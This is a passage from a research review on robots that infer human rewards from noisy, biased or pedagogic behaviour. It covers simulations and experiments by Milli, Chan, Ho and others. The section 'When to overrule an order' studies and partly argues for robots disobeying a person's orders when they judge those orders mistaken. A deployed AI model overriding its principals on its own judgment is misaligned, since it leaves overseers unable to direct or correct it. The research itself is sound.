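φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here θ denotes the true weights, and φ(τ) measures how close the path stays to each landmark. φ_θ is the average φ the robot would expect from someone with those weights, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match that expectation. In one example, the human visits both good areas on the map, while the expert visits only the better one.

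Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 sets of weights at random and had both simulated humans demonstrate each set. The robot that learned from the teacher had lower regret, and its inferred reward was closer to the true one on both of their measures. The teacher's advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 landmarks than with 10, which they took as a sign that fewer landmarks are easier to teach.

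They then varied how reliable the robot expected the teacher to be by changing λ, the parameter in maximum-entropy IRL that plays the role of β. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value of λ.

A smaller example shows why. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 and a second prize worth either 0.9 or 0.1, and the robot expects the person to divide her time between them according to the Boltzmann formula. This is the share of her time that it expects her to spend at the second prize:

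| Assumed β | Second prize worth 0.9 | Second prize worth 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 40% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.7% | almost 0% |

At β = 0 the robot learns nothing, because it expects the same behaviour whatever the human wants. At β = 50 it expects her to head for the first prize in both cases, so she has no good way to show the robot what the second prize is worth in a short demonstration. At β = 4 she can show this by how she divides her time.

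The best λ is the setting that lets the teacher in the experiment express the most. It does not measure how noisy she is, because she plans her path and makes no random errors. The result depends on her adapting to the robot. When λ changes, φ_θ changes too, and she aims for the new target. A literal human would not adapt, so the result gives no reason to misstate that human's β.

### When to overrule an order

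In many tasks, a person gives orders and a robot carries them out. If the person sometimes gives the wrong order, a robot that has learned from their earlier orders may be right to ignore the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared robots that infer what the person wants with one that always obeys.

Each round of the game has ten new actions, each described by ten features. The person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and only she knows the weights. She orders an action according to the Boltzmann formula with a β of 0.5 (the paper uses the inverse, 2). The robot sees her order and then takes the action it estimates is best. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns compared with obeying.

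In the two-tool task, suppose that the person has the same job every day and that, with a β of 1, she orders the right tool 73.1% of the time. An obedient robot earns an average of 0.731 a day. A robot that fetches whichever tool she has ordered more often is right 95% of the time once it has heard 11 orders, so its advantage over the obedient robot that day is 0.22. If her β is only 0.5, she orders the right tool 62.2% of the time, and the advantage eventually reaches 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the more reliable person. But her orders are also weaker evidence of which tool she needs, so after 11 of them the advantage is only 0.18. Milli and colleagues also found in their simulations that the robot's eventual advantage is larger with a less reliable person but takes longer to reach.

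A robot that has the correct model and acts on its average estimate of the weights provably never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. The two do equally well only if the human's orders contain no errors. The first robot is less obedient, however, since in the long run it follows an order only when that order is the best one available.

A simpler robot uses the weights that make the human's orders most probable, with no prior belief about them. Milli and colleagues proved that if any other robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would obey her first order, this one will too. They also proved that a wrong β does not change what it does, because the error only rescales the weights. The Bayesian robot's actions can change, because its prior fixes the scale of the weights.

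Leaving out relevant features does more harm than adding irrelevant ones. If the robot knows about only one of the ten features, only the actions with the most or the least of that feature can seem best to it, so it treats an order for any of the other eight actions as a mistake. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could earn less than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but they still outperformed the obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

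Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders whatever they are. For each order, it works out the most likely weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. They almost always would if the robot has the right features. If they often wouldn't, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without this check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

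The check detects orders that no weights can explain, but a habit may not produce any. Suppose the person who wants job B picks tool A 73.1% of the time because it is nearer, and orders it just as often. Each order makes sense on its own, so the check misses the habit. An obedient robot brings her the right tool 26.9% of the time, while a robot that follows the majority of her orders ends up never bringing it. The guarantee that inference outperforms obedience doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the robot has the right model of her errors.

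Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should lean towards obedience while their models are unreliable. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does as it is asked is not useful and may be unsafe. They add that machines are also sometimes wrong, so operators should not always have to accept a refusal.

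### Helping a person who is still finding out

The person giving orders may also be unsure what she wants. *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, 2017) gives the example of someone who likes either tea or coffee but doesn't yet know which. She gets a reward of 1 for the drink she likes and 0 for the other, and making a drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. A robot that assumes she knows her own taste watches what she makes on the first day and makes the same drink from then on. Her first choice was a guess, so her reward averages 0.5 a day. She would do better without the robot, because she would soon find out which drink she likes and get 0.9 a day. The best robot makes her a drink on the first day so that she can learn from it, lets her choose on the second, and makes that drink every day afterwards, which gives her 1 a day.

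Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a larger version in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines, or arms, with unknown odds, and is the standard model of learning by trial and error. Their version has four arms that each pay 1 or 0, and a game lasts 50 rounds. In each round, the person proposes an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and only the person sees the payout.

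One of the simulated humans follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. She proposes the last arm again if it gave a reward and switches to a random other arm if it didn't. This is a poor way to play alone, because she abandons even the best arm after every unlucky pull. With a robot that knows her rule, her regret over the 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted player. She gained 3.75 from the robot's help, which suggests that her regret alone was about 7.

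She is easy to help because the robot can infer every payout from her proposals. She proposes the arm the robot just pulled again if it paid 1 and switches if it paid 0, so the robot can reconstruct all the results and use any learning strategy, including the best one. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot with this partner can match the best possible player, and they attribute the remaining gap of 0.3 to their approximate training method.

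A strategy that works better when the human plays alone therefore does not always work better when she plays with the robot. Across 12 human strategies, the pair's regret tended to be lower when her first five proposals revealed more about which arm was best (a correlation of −0.82). Strategies with less randomness were generally easier to assist. The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift shrinks if the robot can see her choice only by letting her pull an arm, because every proposal is then also a real move.

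All of this requires the robot to know how the human learns. The next table shows the change in total reward, compared with having no robot, for three of the assumptions that Chan and colleagues tested. An "ε-greedy" human proposes the arm with the best record so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise.

| How the human plays | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes she already knows the best arm | Robot assumes she is ε-greedy |
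|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |
| knows the best arm, with slips | +1.46 | +1.46 | +0.24 |

(Thompson sampling proposes each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best. The upper-credible-limit player favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise. The Gittins index is close to optimal, so a robot has almost nothing to add.)

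A robot that assumes the person already knows what she wants makes four of the five learners worse off than no robot at all, because it mistakes her early experiments for considered choices. After five proposals from an ε-greedy player, this robot's belief is further from the truth than the uniform prior it started with. Assuming that she is ε-greedy helps every learner except the near-optimal one, even when she learns in some other way. The choice of learning model still matters, because assuming that she uses the Gittins index helps only the upper-credible-limit player.

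The mistake can also be permanent. Suppose the person's first pull of the best arm gives no reward, so she proposes another arm from then on. A robot that pulls her most frequent proposal never gives her more evidence about the best arm. Chan and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability to a person who always proposes the arm with the best record. They also proved that a robot can avoid it by pulling every arm occasionally, at an ever lower rate, and otherwise pulling her most frequent proposal. This works if she proposes the arm with the best record more often than any other. In a version of the game where the robot acts first and can either pull an arm or let her choose, the trained robots behaved much like the best robot in the tea and coffee example. They tried the arms for her, watched what she chose, and then pulled that arm for the remaining rounds.

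The human strategies here are textbook algorithms, which Chan and colleagues list as a main limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) models a more realistic player, a person who avoids risk, and has the robot learn her preferences among kinds of reward instead of among arms. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for a wider class of learners, but these concern what a robot can infer from a person's choices. The bandit robot also controls what the person gets to learn.

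### Planning around a partner's mistakes

A robot can also influence which choices the person faces, and so what it learns from them. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, studied a game in which the robot announces its policy at the start of each episode and the person then plans her own. In their maze, the robot and the person move a cart around a 7-by-7 grid that contains three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3. Only the person knows where the prizes are. At each step, the robot unlocks two of the four doors around the cart and the person chooses which way to push, so each policy the robot announces gives her a different maze.

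Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that if a person makes no errors and a robot can create any environment, the robot can find one in which her behaviour reveals her whole reward function, up to its scale and an added constant. They call the assumption that a robot can create any environment very strong, since real robots have far less control. Their simulations used a Boltzmann-rational person with a β of 10, and the robot had to infer both β and her reward function. One robot chose a new policy after each episode using what it had learned so far, while another kept watching her respond to the same initial policy. Both improved with more episodes, but the first learned the reward function much more accurately and had lower regret. The result was the same in randomly generated tasks with 200 states.

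A robot that knows the reward must still plan for the person's errors. If she always responds optimally, the robot can follow its part of the best joint plan. Otherwise, that plan may give her too many opportunities to make mistakes. Suppose she can go left to a prize worth 3, or right to a room where the robot can unlock a prize worth 1. Her β is 1, and she knows what the robot will do.

- If the robot will unlock the smaller prize, she goes right by mistake 11.9% of the time, and the pair earns 2.76 on average.
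- If the robot will keep it locked, going right is worth nothing to her. She does so only 4.7% of the time, and the pair earns 2.86.

The robot should therefore commit to keeping the prize locked, even though unlocking it would be better once she is in the room. Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that with a noisily rational partner, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point, and this is a simple case of that result. Ordinary backwards planning relies on such a policy existing and would always unlock the prize.

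Their own planner also works backwards, so it can miss solutions like this one. But it separately tracks the reward the person expects and the reward the pair will actually get given her errors. In both the maze and the random tasks, it consistently outperformed a robot that played its half of the best joint plan. The advantage was largest when her β was low and almost disappeared at a β of 20.

These tasks are all small, but in 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants for their Minecraft building game, where each player has more than 20,000 possible actions. Players gain 1 point for correctly placing or breaking a block and lose 1 point for doing it incorrectly. The simulated human imitates recorded play instead of following a formula such as Boltzmann's. Alone, it completes only 70.8% of the goal house on average, with 200 building actions.

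An assistant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gave this human no help. Laidlaw and colleagues think it learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points. The best of several improved versions built 7.2% of the house. Their own method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. With this assistant, the pair completed 79.8% of the house, and the human needed only 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house.

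Those averages come from 1,000 games with houses that the assistant had not seen in training. However, Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested these assistants with the same simulated human, so the comparison corresponds to the cells in the table of kitchen results where the robot's model of the human is correct.

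## Simulations of reward inference from biased demonstrations

When a person and a robot fail at a shared task, it is hard to tell whether the person's mistakes caused the failure or the robot misread her goal. Researchers isolate the robot's inference errors by simulating a person with a known reward function and a known bias acting alone. They then measure how much probability the robot assigns to the true reward function after observing her actions.

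The most systematic study of this kind is *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021). They simulate the person because experimenters cannot choose a volunteer's biases and do not know her true reward function. Inferring that function from her behaviour or her own reports would require the same human model they were trying to test.

### Eight changes to one equation

The starting point is an expected-value human who acts as if the robot were not there. She works out the value V of each state s by repeating the Bellman update until the values settle:

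V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r(s, a, s′; θ) + γ V(s′))

Here P is the probability of each next state s′, r is the reward for the move and γ is the discount factor. She then takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this equation and set its strength with a parameter.

| Bias | What changes | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| noise (Boltzmann) | the maximum | an average over actions, weighted by exp(β × value) |
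| illusion of control | P | she raises each probability to the power n and rescales |
| optimism or pessimism | P | she multiplies each probability by exp(ω × value of that outcome) and rescales |
| loss aversion | r | gains and losses shrink to log(1 + size), and losses count c times |
| attention to peaks | the sum of r and γV | the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV |
| heavy discounting | γ | a smaller γ |
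| short horizon | the number of updates | she stops after h steps |
| hyperbolic discounting | the sum of r and γV | (r + V) / (1 + kV) |

Suppose a move works 80% of the time. With n = 2, the person believes it works 94% of the time. With n = 0.1, she believes it works 53% of the time, so she thinks she has almost no control.

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action led to one of two possible next states. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The robot saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. It knew the bias and its strength and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any remaining uncertainty came from the behaviour itself.

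The score was log loss, which is −ln of the probability that the robot gives to the true reward. A robot that is certain of the true reward scores 0, and one that has learned nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16. The score has no upper limit, and a robot that gives the true reward a probability of one in a million scores 13.8.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

Seven of the eight biases, at some strength, allowed better inference than error-free behaviour did. Loss aversion was the exception. The advantage grew as the robot saw more steps. After 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist (ω = 3.16), followed by the person with n = 0.1 and then by a noisily rational one with β = 10. (The second of these has the opposite of an illusion of control.)

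These rankings compare the best setting of each bias with the error-free person. Many settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse, so a typical biased person is not necessarily more informative.

An error-free person reveals a detail of her reward only where that detail changes her best action. In a second experiment, Chan and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with a hole and two prizes. From some squares, an error-free person always walks around the hole to a prize worth 4, whether the smaller prize is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead takes the smaller prize if it is worth anything, so the robot can learn about that prize from her route.

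Mutual information measures this difference:

I(θ; policy) = H(θ) − H(θ | policy)

H(θ) is the robot's initial uncertainty about the reward. H(θ | policy) is the average uncertainty that remains once the robot knows how the person would act in every state, and it equals the log loss of a robot with the correct human model. The difference between the two, the mutual information, is therefore the most that any inference method could learn from the person's behaviour.

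One driving simulation is simple enough to check by hand. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while keeping to her target speed. The four possible reward functions differ only in how much she cares about keeping that speed. She replans continually, looking 3, 5 or 7 time steps ahead.

| Steps she looks ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
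| 3 | 0.690 |

A robot that considered all four reward functions equally likely would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver who looks 7 steps ahead merges between the two cars under all four, so the robot can learn almost nothing from her driving. A driver who looks 3 or 5 steps ahead merges if she cares little about speed, but leaves the road to overtake the front car if she cares a lot. The log loss for 3 steps is almost exactly ln 2, or 0.693, the expected value if two reward functions lead to each manoeuvre. The log loss for 5 steps is almost exactly 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.824, the expected value if three lead to one manoeuvre and one to the other.

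Chan and colleagues also proved that a noisily rational person can be far more informative than an error-free one. Suppose one action earns θ, a positive whole number, and the other earns 0. An error-free person always takes the first action, so her choices reveal nothing about θ. A noisily rational person takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which is different for every θ. Knowing her exact choice probabilities would therefore identify θ, however many values θ could have.

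This advantage is smaller in practice because the robot has to estimate the choice probabilities from the choices it sees. With β = 1, the person errs 0.67% of the time when θ is 5 and 0.25% of the time when θ is 6, so the robot can rarely distinguish the two values from a hundred choices. The robot also has to know β, because choices alone reveal only the product βθ.

The robot can copy the error-free person without knowing θ, but this works only until the situation changes. Suppose the second action now leads to the prize θ with probability 2/7 and otherwise loses 1, while the first earns nothing. The second action is worth taking only if θ is at least 3, and the error-free person's earlier choices provide no evidence about whether it is. Chan and colleagues used a family of such changes to prove that a robot may need to know θ exactly.

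A person who is still learning can also reveal preferences that an expert's behaviour would hide. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe two actions that each lead to an apple or a banana. If both fruits are equally likely whichever action she takes, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choice doesn't reveal which fruit she likes. A learner who doesn't yet know this tends to repeat an action that gave her the fruit she likes and to switch after getting the other, so a robot that sees the outcomes can tell which she prefers. In their grid simulations, the learner was more informative than a fixed noisily rational person when β was 2, but less informative when β was 10.

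### When the robot mistakes bias for noise

In the simulations so far, the robot knew the person's bias. Chan and colleagues then had it assume the person was noisily rational with β = 10, whatever their actual bias was. The harm from this wrong assumption was much larger than the differences in score between correctly modelled biases. In some cases the robot would have scored better by ignoring the person's behaviour and keeping its prior.

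In one example, a short-sighted person walks across the ice grid, which has one prize near the bottom and another further away at the top. She plans at most four steps ahead, so only the bottom prize affects her decision, and she walks to it. A noisily rational person would do that only if the top prize were not worth much more. The robot therefore infers that she places little value on the top prize, although she never considered it.

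This can be worse than learning nothing, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the near prize is worth 1, the far prize is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 3, and the robot assumes β = 2. The walker goes to the near prize in both cases. The table gives the robot's average log loss over the two cases, ignoring distance and discounting.

| Walks seen | Robot that assumes noise | Robot that knows she is short-sighted |
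|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3.71 | 0.69 |

After one walk, the first robot gives the higher value a probability of only 2.4%. More walks make it more certain but no more accurate. Its top guess is still right half the time, the same as with no evidence, so the log loss here measures misplaced confidence. Whether that confidence causes harm depends on how the robot uses it. Hong and colleagues guarantee a small error in the reward only when the error in the human model is small, so this result does not contradict theirs.

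Giving the robot more parameters to adjust does not always help. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends to overlook patches of ice on the road. The robot was given her true reward for reaching the goal and her penalties for collisions. To fit her behaviour, it could adjust β, a rate of random actions, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice between traffic cones. Even the best fit was poor. The simulated driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A model that included her attention fitted much better.

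The same study simulated 1,000 drivers with different attention biases and tried to recover each bias from 125 drives. The robot recovered a tendency to overlook cones more accurately than a tendency to overlook parked cars. Hitting a parked car has such serious consequences that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so their driving revealed less about it. Designers may therefore find a bias hardest to measure where mistakes have the most serious consequences.

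### Models that are only roughly right

Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still led to much better inference than the noisily rational model did. They also simulated two kinds of short-sighted people, one with a fixed horizon and one with heavy discounting, and had the robot assume the wrong kind each time. Its inference was still better than with the noisily rational model.

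Giles and Chan found something similar with learners. Their robot had to identify one of 25 reward functions, so it started with a probability of 4% for the true one. When it modelled a learner as a noisily rational person who was not learning, that probability was barely above 4% after 181 attempts at the task. When it modelled her as learning but assumed the wrong details of her learning rule, it often did much better. For one learner, the probability was at least 20% across most of the range of rules it might assume. The robot misinterpreted the earliest attempts most, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

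These results are encouraging for a robot that only has to avoid the worst errors. Getting more information from a biased person than from an error-free one is harder, and Chan and colleagues say that it still requires a precise model. A robot can learn such a model from data, but in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), the benefit of the learned model was much smaller than the loss from the approximate planner it required. The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) skips the planner and learns from examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. It came close to the best possible score on the same benchmark.

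### Options the person did not have

A robot's model of a person also includes an assumption about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright design caught her eye, without noticing the cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes bright packets and high prices.

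The choice set is the set of options available to the person. The robot's errors about this set are classified by whether the best option was open to her, and by whether the robot's list omits options she has, includes options she lacks, or does both. The simulations cover only cases where the person's choice is on the robot's list, because a choice outside it would at least let the robot learn that the list is wrong.

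In the simulations, an error-free person demonstrated a path across a grid with lava in it, and the robot inferred how much she minded the lava and each extra step. There were 24 cases for each kind of error. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that has the right list, so it can be negative.

| Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list of her options | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
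| yes | too short | 0.04 |
| yes | too long | −0.04 |
| yes | leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| no | too long | 0.23 |
| no | leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

(If the best option is on the robot's list but was not open to her, the list cannot simply be too short.)

The errors in the first three rows did almost no harm on average. Swapping the robot's list with the person's turns the kind of error in the first row into the kind in the second, and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that the average regret is zero if each pair of lists is equally likely in either order and the person would choose the same option from both lists. The result does not apply to a designer who always errs in the same direction.

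In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person can take only two paths, both long and full of lava, and chooses the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options includes the path she chose but omits the worse one, and adds several shorter paths with less lava. Her path is now the longest on the list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she prefers long paths and lava. If the list had included the worse path, the robot could have seen that she avoided some lava. Such failures were rare but large. The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but regret reached 24.7 in the worst case in the last row.

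### Should the robot assume more options or fewer?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards a long list, because it makes harmless errors more likely but disastrous ones less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for a short one. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but even her best attempt spills most of the coffee because she is not skilled enough to keep the cup level.

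Put numbers on this. Suppose the robot considers two goals, keeping the coffee in and spilling it, and thinks them equally likely at first. Each quarter of a cup adds or subtracts 1, and the robot assumes β = 1. The person can spill either three quarters or all of it, and she spills three quarters every time. This is how sure the robot becomes that she wants to keep the coffee in:

| What the robot thinks she could have spilled | One demonstration | Five demonstrations |
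|---|---|---|
| three quarters or all (correct) | 73% | 99% |
| anything from none to all, in quarters | 12% | below 0.01% |
| only three quarters | 50% | 50% |

The robot with the long list becomes certain that she wants to spill coffee, and the robot with the shortest possible list learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that these are the worst cases of adding options the person did not have and omitting options she did have, when she makes no mistakes and the robot knows it. Her choice is then the best of her options under her true reward. It is still the best if the robot omits some of the other options, so the robot never rules out her true reward, but an added option may be better than her choice and lead the robot to rule that reward out.

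They also concluded that long lists make a robot overconfident, but in Freedman and colleagues' simulations they left it underconfident on average. The results differ because of how the robot models noise. An extra option can only rule out more rewards if the robot assumes the person makes no errors, but if it assumes she is noisy, the option can raise or lower its confidence, depending on what it is. In the two-tool task with β = 1, one pick of tool A makes the robot 73% sure that she wants job A. This falls to 67% if the robot wrongly thinks there was a second copy of A, and rises to 79% if it wrongly thinks there was a second copy of B.

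The choice between a long and a short list of options depends on whether the person could do what she really wanted. If she could, and she makes no errors, her choice remains the best on the robot's list however many options the robot adds. If she could not, a long list leads the robot to mistake her limitations for preferences, so a short list is safer for a beginner with a joystick. The simulations also provide little evidence for long lists. Their average advantage of 0.04 came from only 24 cases with a standard deviation of 0.49, so it could easily be chance.

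The robot still needs to find a suitable list, and it cannot wait for the person to demonstrate all her options, because she avoids the bad ones. In one example with two options and β = 5, there is at most a 29% chance that she shows the worse one at least once in 50 attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore have the robot generate alternatives from her own demonstrations. It adds small random errors to her path, or works out what would have happened if she had used the joystick less or changed direction less often. These clumsier attempts would usually have spilled more coffee than she did, so the robot can infer that she was trying not to spill it. The proof does not fully cover this method, because she may not have been able to produce every alternative.

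The simulations covered four tasks. In one, the person could see only part of a field of lava, and in another, the person had to steer three cars but could control only one at a time. The method inferred the true reward better than a robot that assumed the person faced no limits. Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks, each designed so that they could not demonstrate it properly. The method again inferred the reward more accurately and led to lower regret, and the students preferred it.

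In a newer approach, the robot doesn't have to guess the person's options. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, had the robot learn from demonstrations how close each situation was to the goal and rewarded it for progress, regardless of which actions the person had used. A real arm moved an object into place in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for an arm that copied the person. The method suits tasks where only the result matters. It would probably not teach an arm to keep coffee level, because moving a tilted cup toward the table still counts as progress.

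### From demonstrations to shared tasks

In nearly all of these simulations, the person's mistakes matter only as evidence about her goals, but in a shared task they also affect the result. The short-sighted driver reveals more about her taste for speed, but she does it by leaving the road. In the kitchen simulations of Malik and colleagues, literal pairs made the right meal less often when the person was noisy, even though the robot had the correct model of her. Any extra information in her mistakes did not make up for the harm. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them. That could make sense in a separate training phase, where a bad demonstration does little harm, but it makes much less sense while the pair is working.

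The simulated person also never sees what the robot has inferred. A real walker who noticed the robot ignoring the far prize might go there next time, or point to it. This could correct the robot sooner than in the simulations. It could also introduce a new error, because she would be walking partly to inform the robot, which would treat her walk as an ordinary choice.

Each simulated person has one main bias of constant strength, whereas real people combine several. Someone who walks to the near prize may be short-sighted, pessimistic about the ice, or both, and each explanation implies something different about how much she values the far prize. Even a single bias can vary from moment to moment. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed existing recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road.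 Their model predicted 64.7% of moves when its foresight changed with the situation and 61.0% when its foresight was fixed.

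## Experiments with people

Researchers decide how a simulated person chooses, but they have to find out how volunteers choose. Which human model describes volunteers best is a separate question from which robot helps them most. In two of the main experiments, the model that described people best did not produce the robot that helped them most.

### Doing a task and showing how

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when somebody else will learn from it. They recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 58. Each participant steered a marker across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants first practised on all eight and found out for themselves which colours were dangerous. In the main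 part, they knew which colours were safe and completed the task once under each reward function.

Half of the participants only collected points, each worth two cents. The other half also collected points, but they knew that another person would watch their route and then use what they had learned from it to cross a different grid. These participants would receive that person's points as well as their own.

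The first group mostly took efficient routes to the goal. The teaching group visited a wider variety of safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the first group. A model of ordinary planning fitted the first group better, and a model of teaching fitted the teaching group better.

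Both groups earned about the same number of points, because walking in circles on safe tiles loses no points. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people would give up reward to teach, as the human in the office-supplies game does.

Ho and colleagues also gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It estimated the rewards more accurately when it learned from the teaching group. A literal robot can thus benefit from teaching even though its algorithm doesn't account for it.

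A second experiment in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it helps observers to know that a demonstration is meant to teach them. New participants each watched one of the 464 recorded routes and judged whether each colour was safe. Half of them had read that the person on the screen knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe.

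Observers had about 50% higher odds of judging correctly when the route came from the teaching group, and 14% higher odds when they had been expecting a teacher. On a scale from 0 to 100, a real teacher raised their confidence by 3.3 points and expecting one raised it by 3.6. Expecting a teacher therefore raised confidence about as much as having one, but improved accuracy much less.

Expecting the demonstrator to teach also seemed to help observers, whether or not the demonstrator was teaching. According to the ranking theorem, an observer who interprets literal behaviour perfectly can't gain by wrongly assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. These observers were probably far from perfect, and being told to expect teaching may have made them watch more closely.

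### Robots that interpret the same routes

Milli and Dragan used the recordings from the 2016 experiment to test their ranking. A literal and a pragmatic robot each watched the routes and guessed which of the eight reward functions was the true one. The robots' models of humans came from the 2018 study, where the parameters had been chosen to make simulated routes resemble real ones.

Of the two mismatched pairs, the literal robot with the teaching group was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with the group that was just doing the task, as the theorem predicts. The theorem also implies that the pragmatic robot should do better than the literal one with a teacher, but here it did slightly worse. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the pragmatic robot did not benefit from correctly assuming that these people were trying to teach.

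When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one, as intended. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in a way that hurt the pragmatic robot more.

Some participants in the teaching group may not have taught. Milli and Dragan checked whether the literal or the pedagogic model better fit each participant. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of participants who were just doing the task, while the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of those in the teaching group.

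They then simulated a population in which 70% of the demonstrations came from the pedagogic model and the rest from the literal one. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. Since 30% of the demonstrations were literal, this drop means that the pragmatic robot misjudged about a third of the literal ones.

People might also switch between teaching and not teaching, so in a second simulation the person chose each step from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. A single α of 0.5 fitted the teaching group best, and with that value the pragmatic robot was still right 97% of the time. With a separate α for each participant, its accuracy again fell to 90%. The individual values tended to cluster towards 0 and 1, so some people taught a lot and others hardly at all. This variation reduces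 accuracy more than the same amount of teaching spread evenly across people, probably because someone who teaches in half her steps still sends clear signals.

Neither simulation explains the whole result. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, but with real people it was not. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unidentified departures from the model. An earlier experiment in the 2016 study offers a possible example. Ho and colleagues asked people to show which of three marked squares was the goal. The teaching model predicted no special behaviour for one of the squares, yet people took a swerving path to it more often when they were teaching, perhaps to make clear where they were heading. A pragmatic robot that relies on the model could not correctly interpret such a swerve.

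The mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' steps far better than either model alone, even when α was only 0.01. A pure model can give almost no probability to a step that a person actually takes, and mixing in a little of the other model prevents this. But when the pragmatic robot used the mixture as its human model, its guesses about the rewards were no more accurate, much as in Milli and Dragan's example with three actions.

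### A pilot in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result for the pragmatic robot a year earlier, in a study they call very preliminary. Twelve people prepared meals on a screen with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. There were three ingredients, and each player had only two moves, so no participant could complete a recipe alone. The robot moved first, and the participant saw its move before choosing. Each participant played four rounds with each robot, one each with two, three, four and five possible recipes.

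Malik and colleagues told participants which kind of robot they had, describing the pragmatic one as a "student" that expected them to teach it and the literal one as an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could.

Over all rounds, the pairs with the pragmatic robot made the right meal somewhat more often, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the pragmatic robot was clearly better with five, and its advantage depended significantly on the number of recipes (p = 0.002). This makes sense, because with few recipes almost any ingredient narrows the choice enough. Still, each participant played only one five-recipe round with each robot, so the clearest finding rests on 12 rounds per robot.

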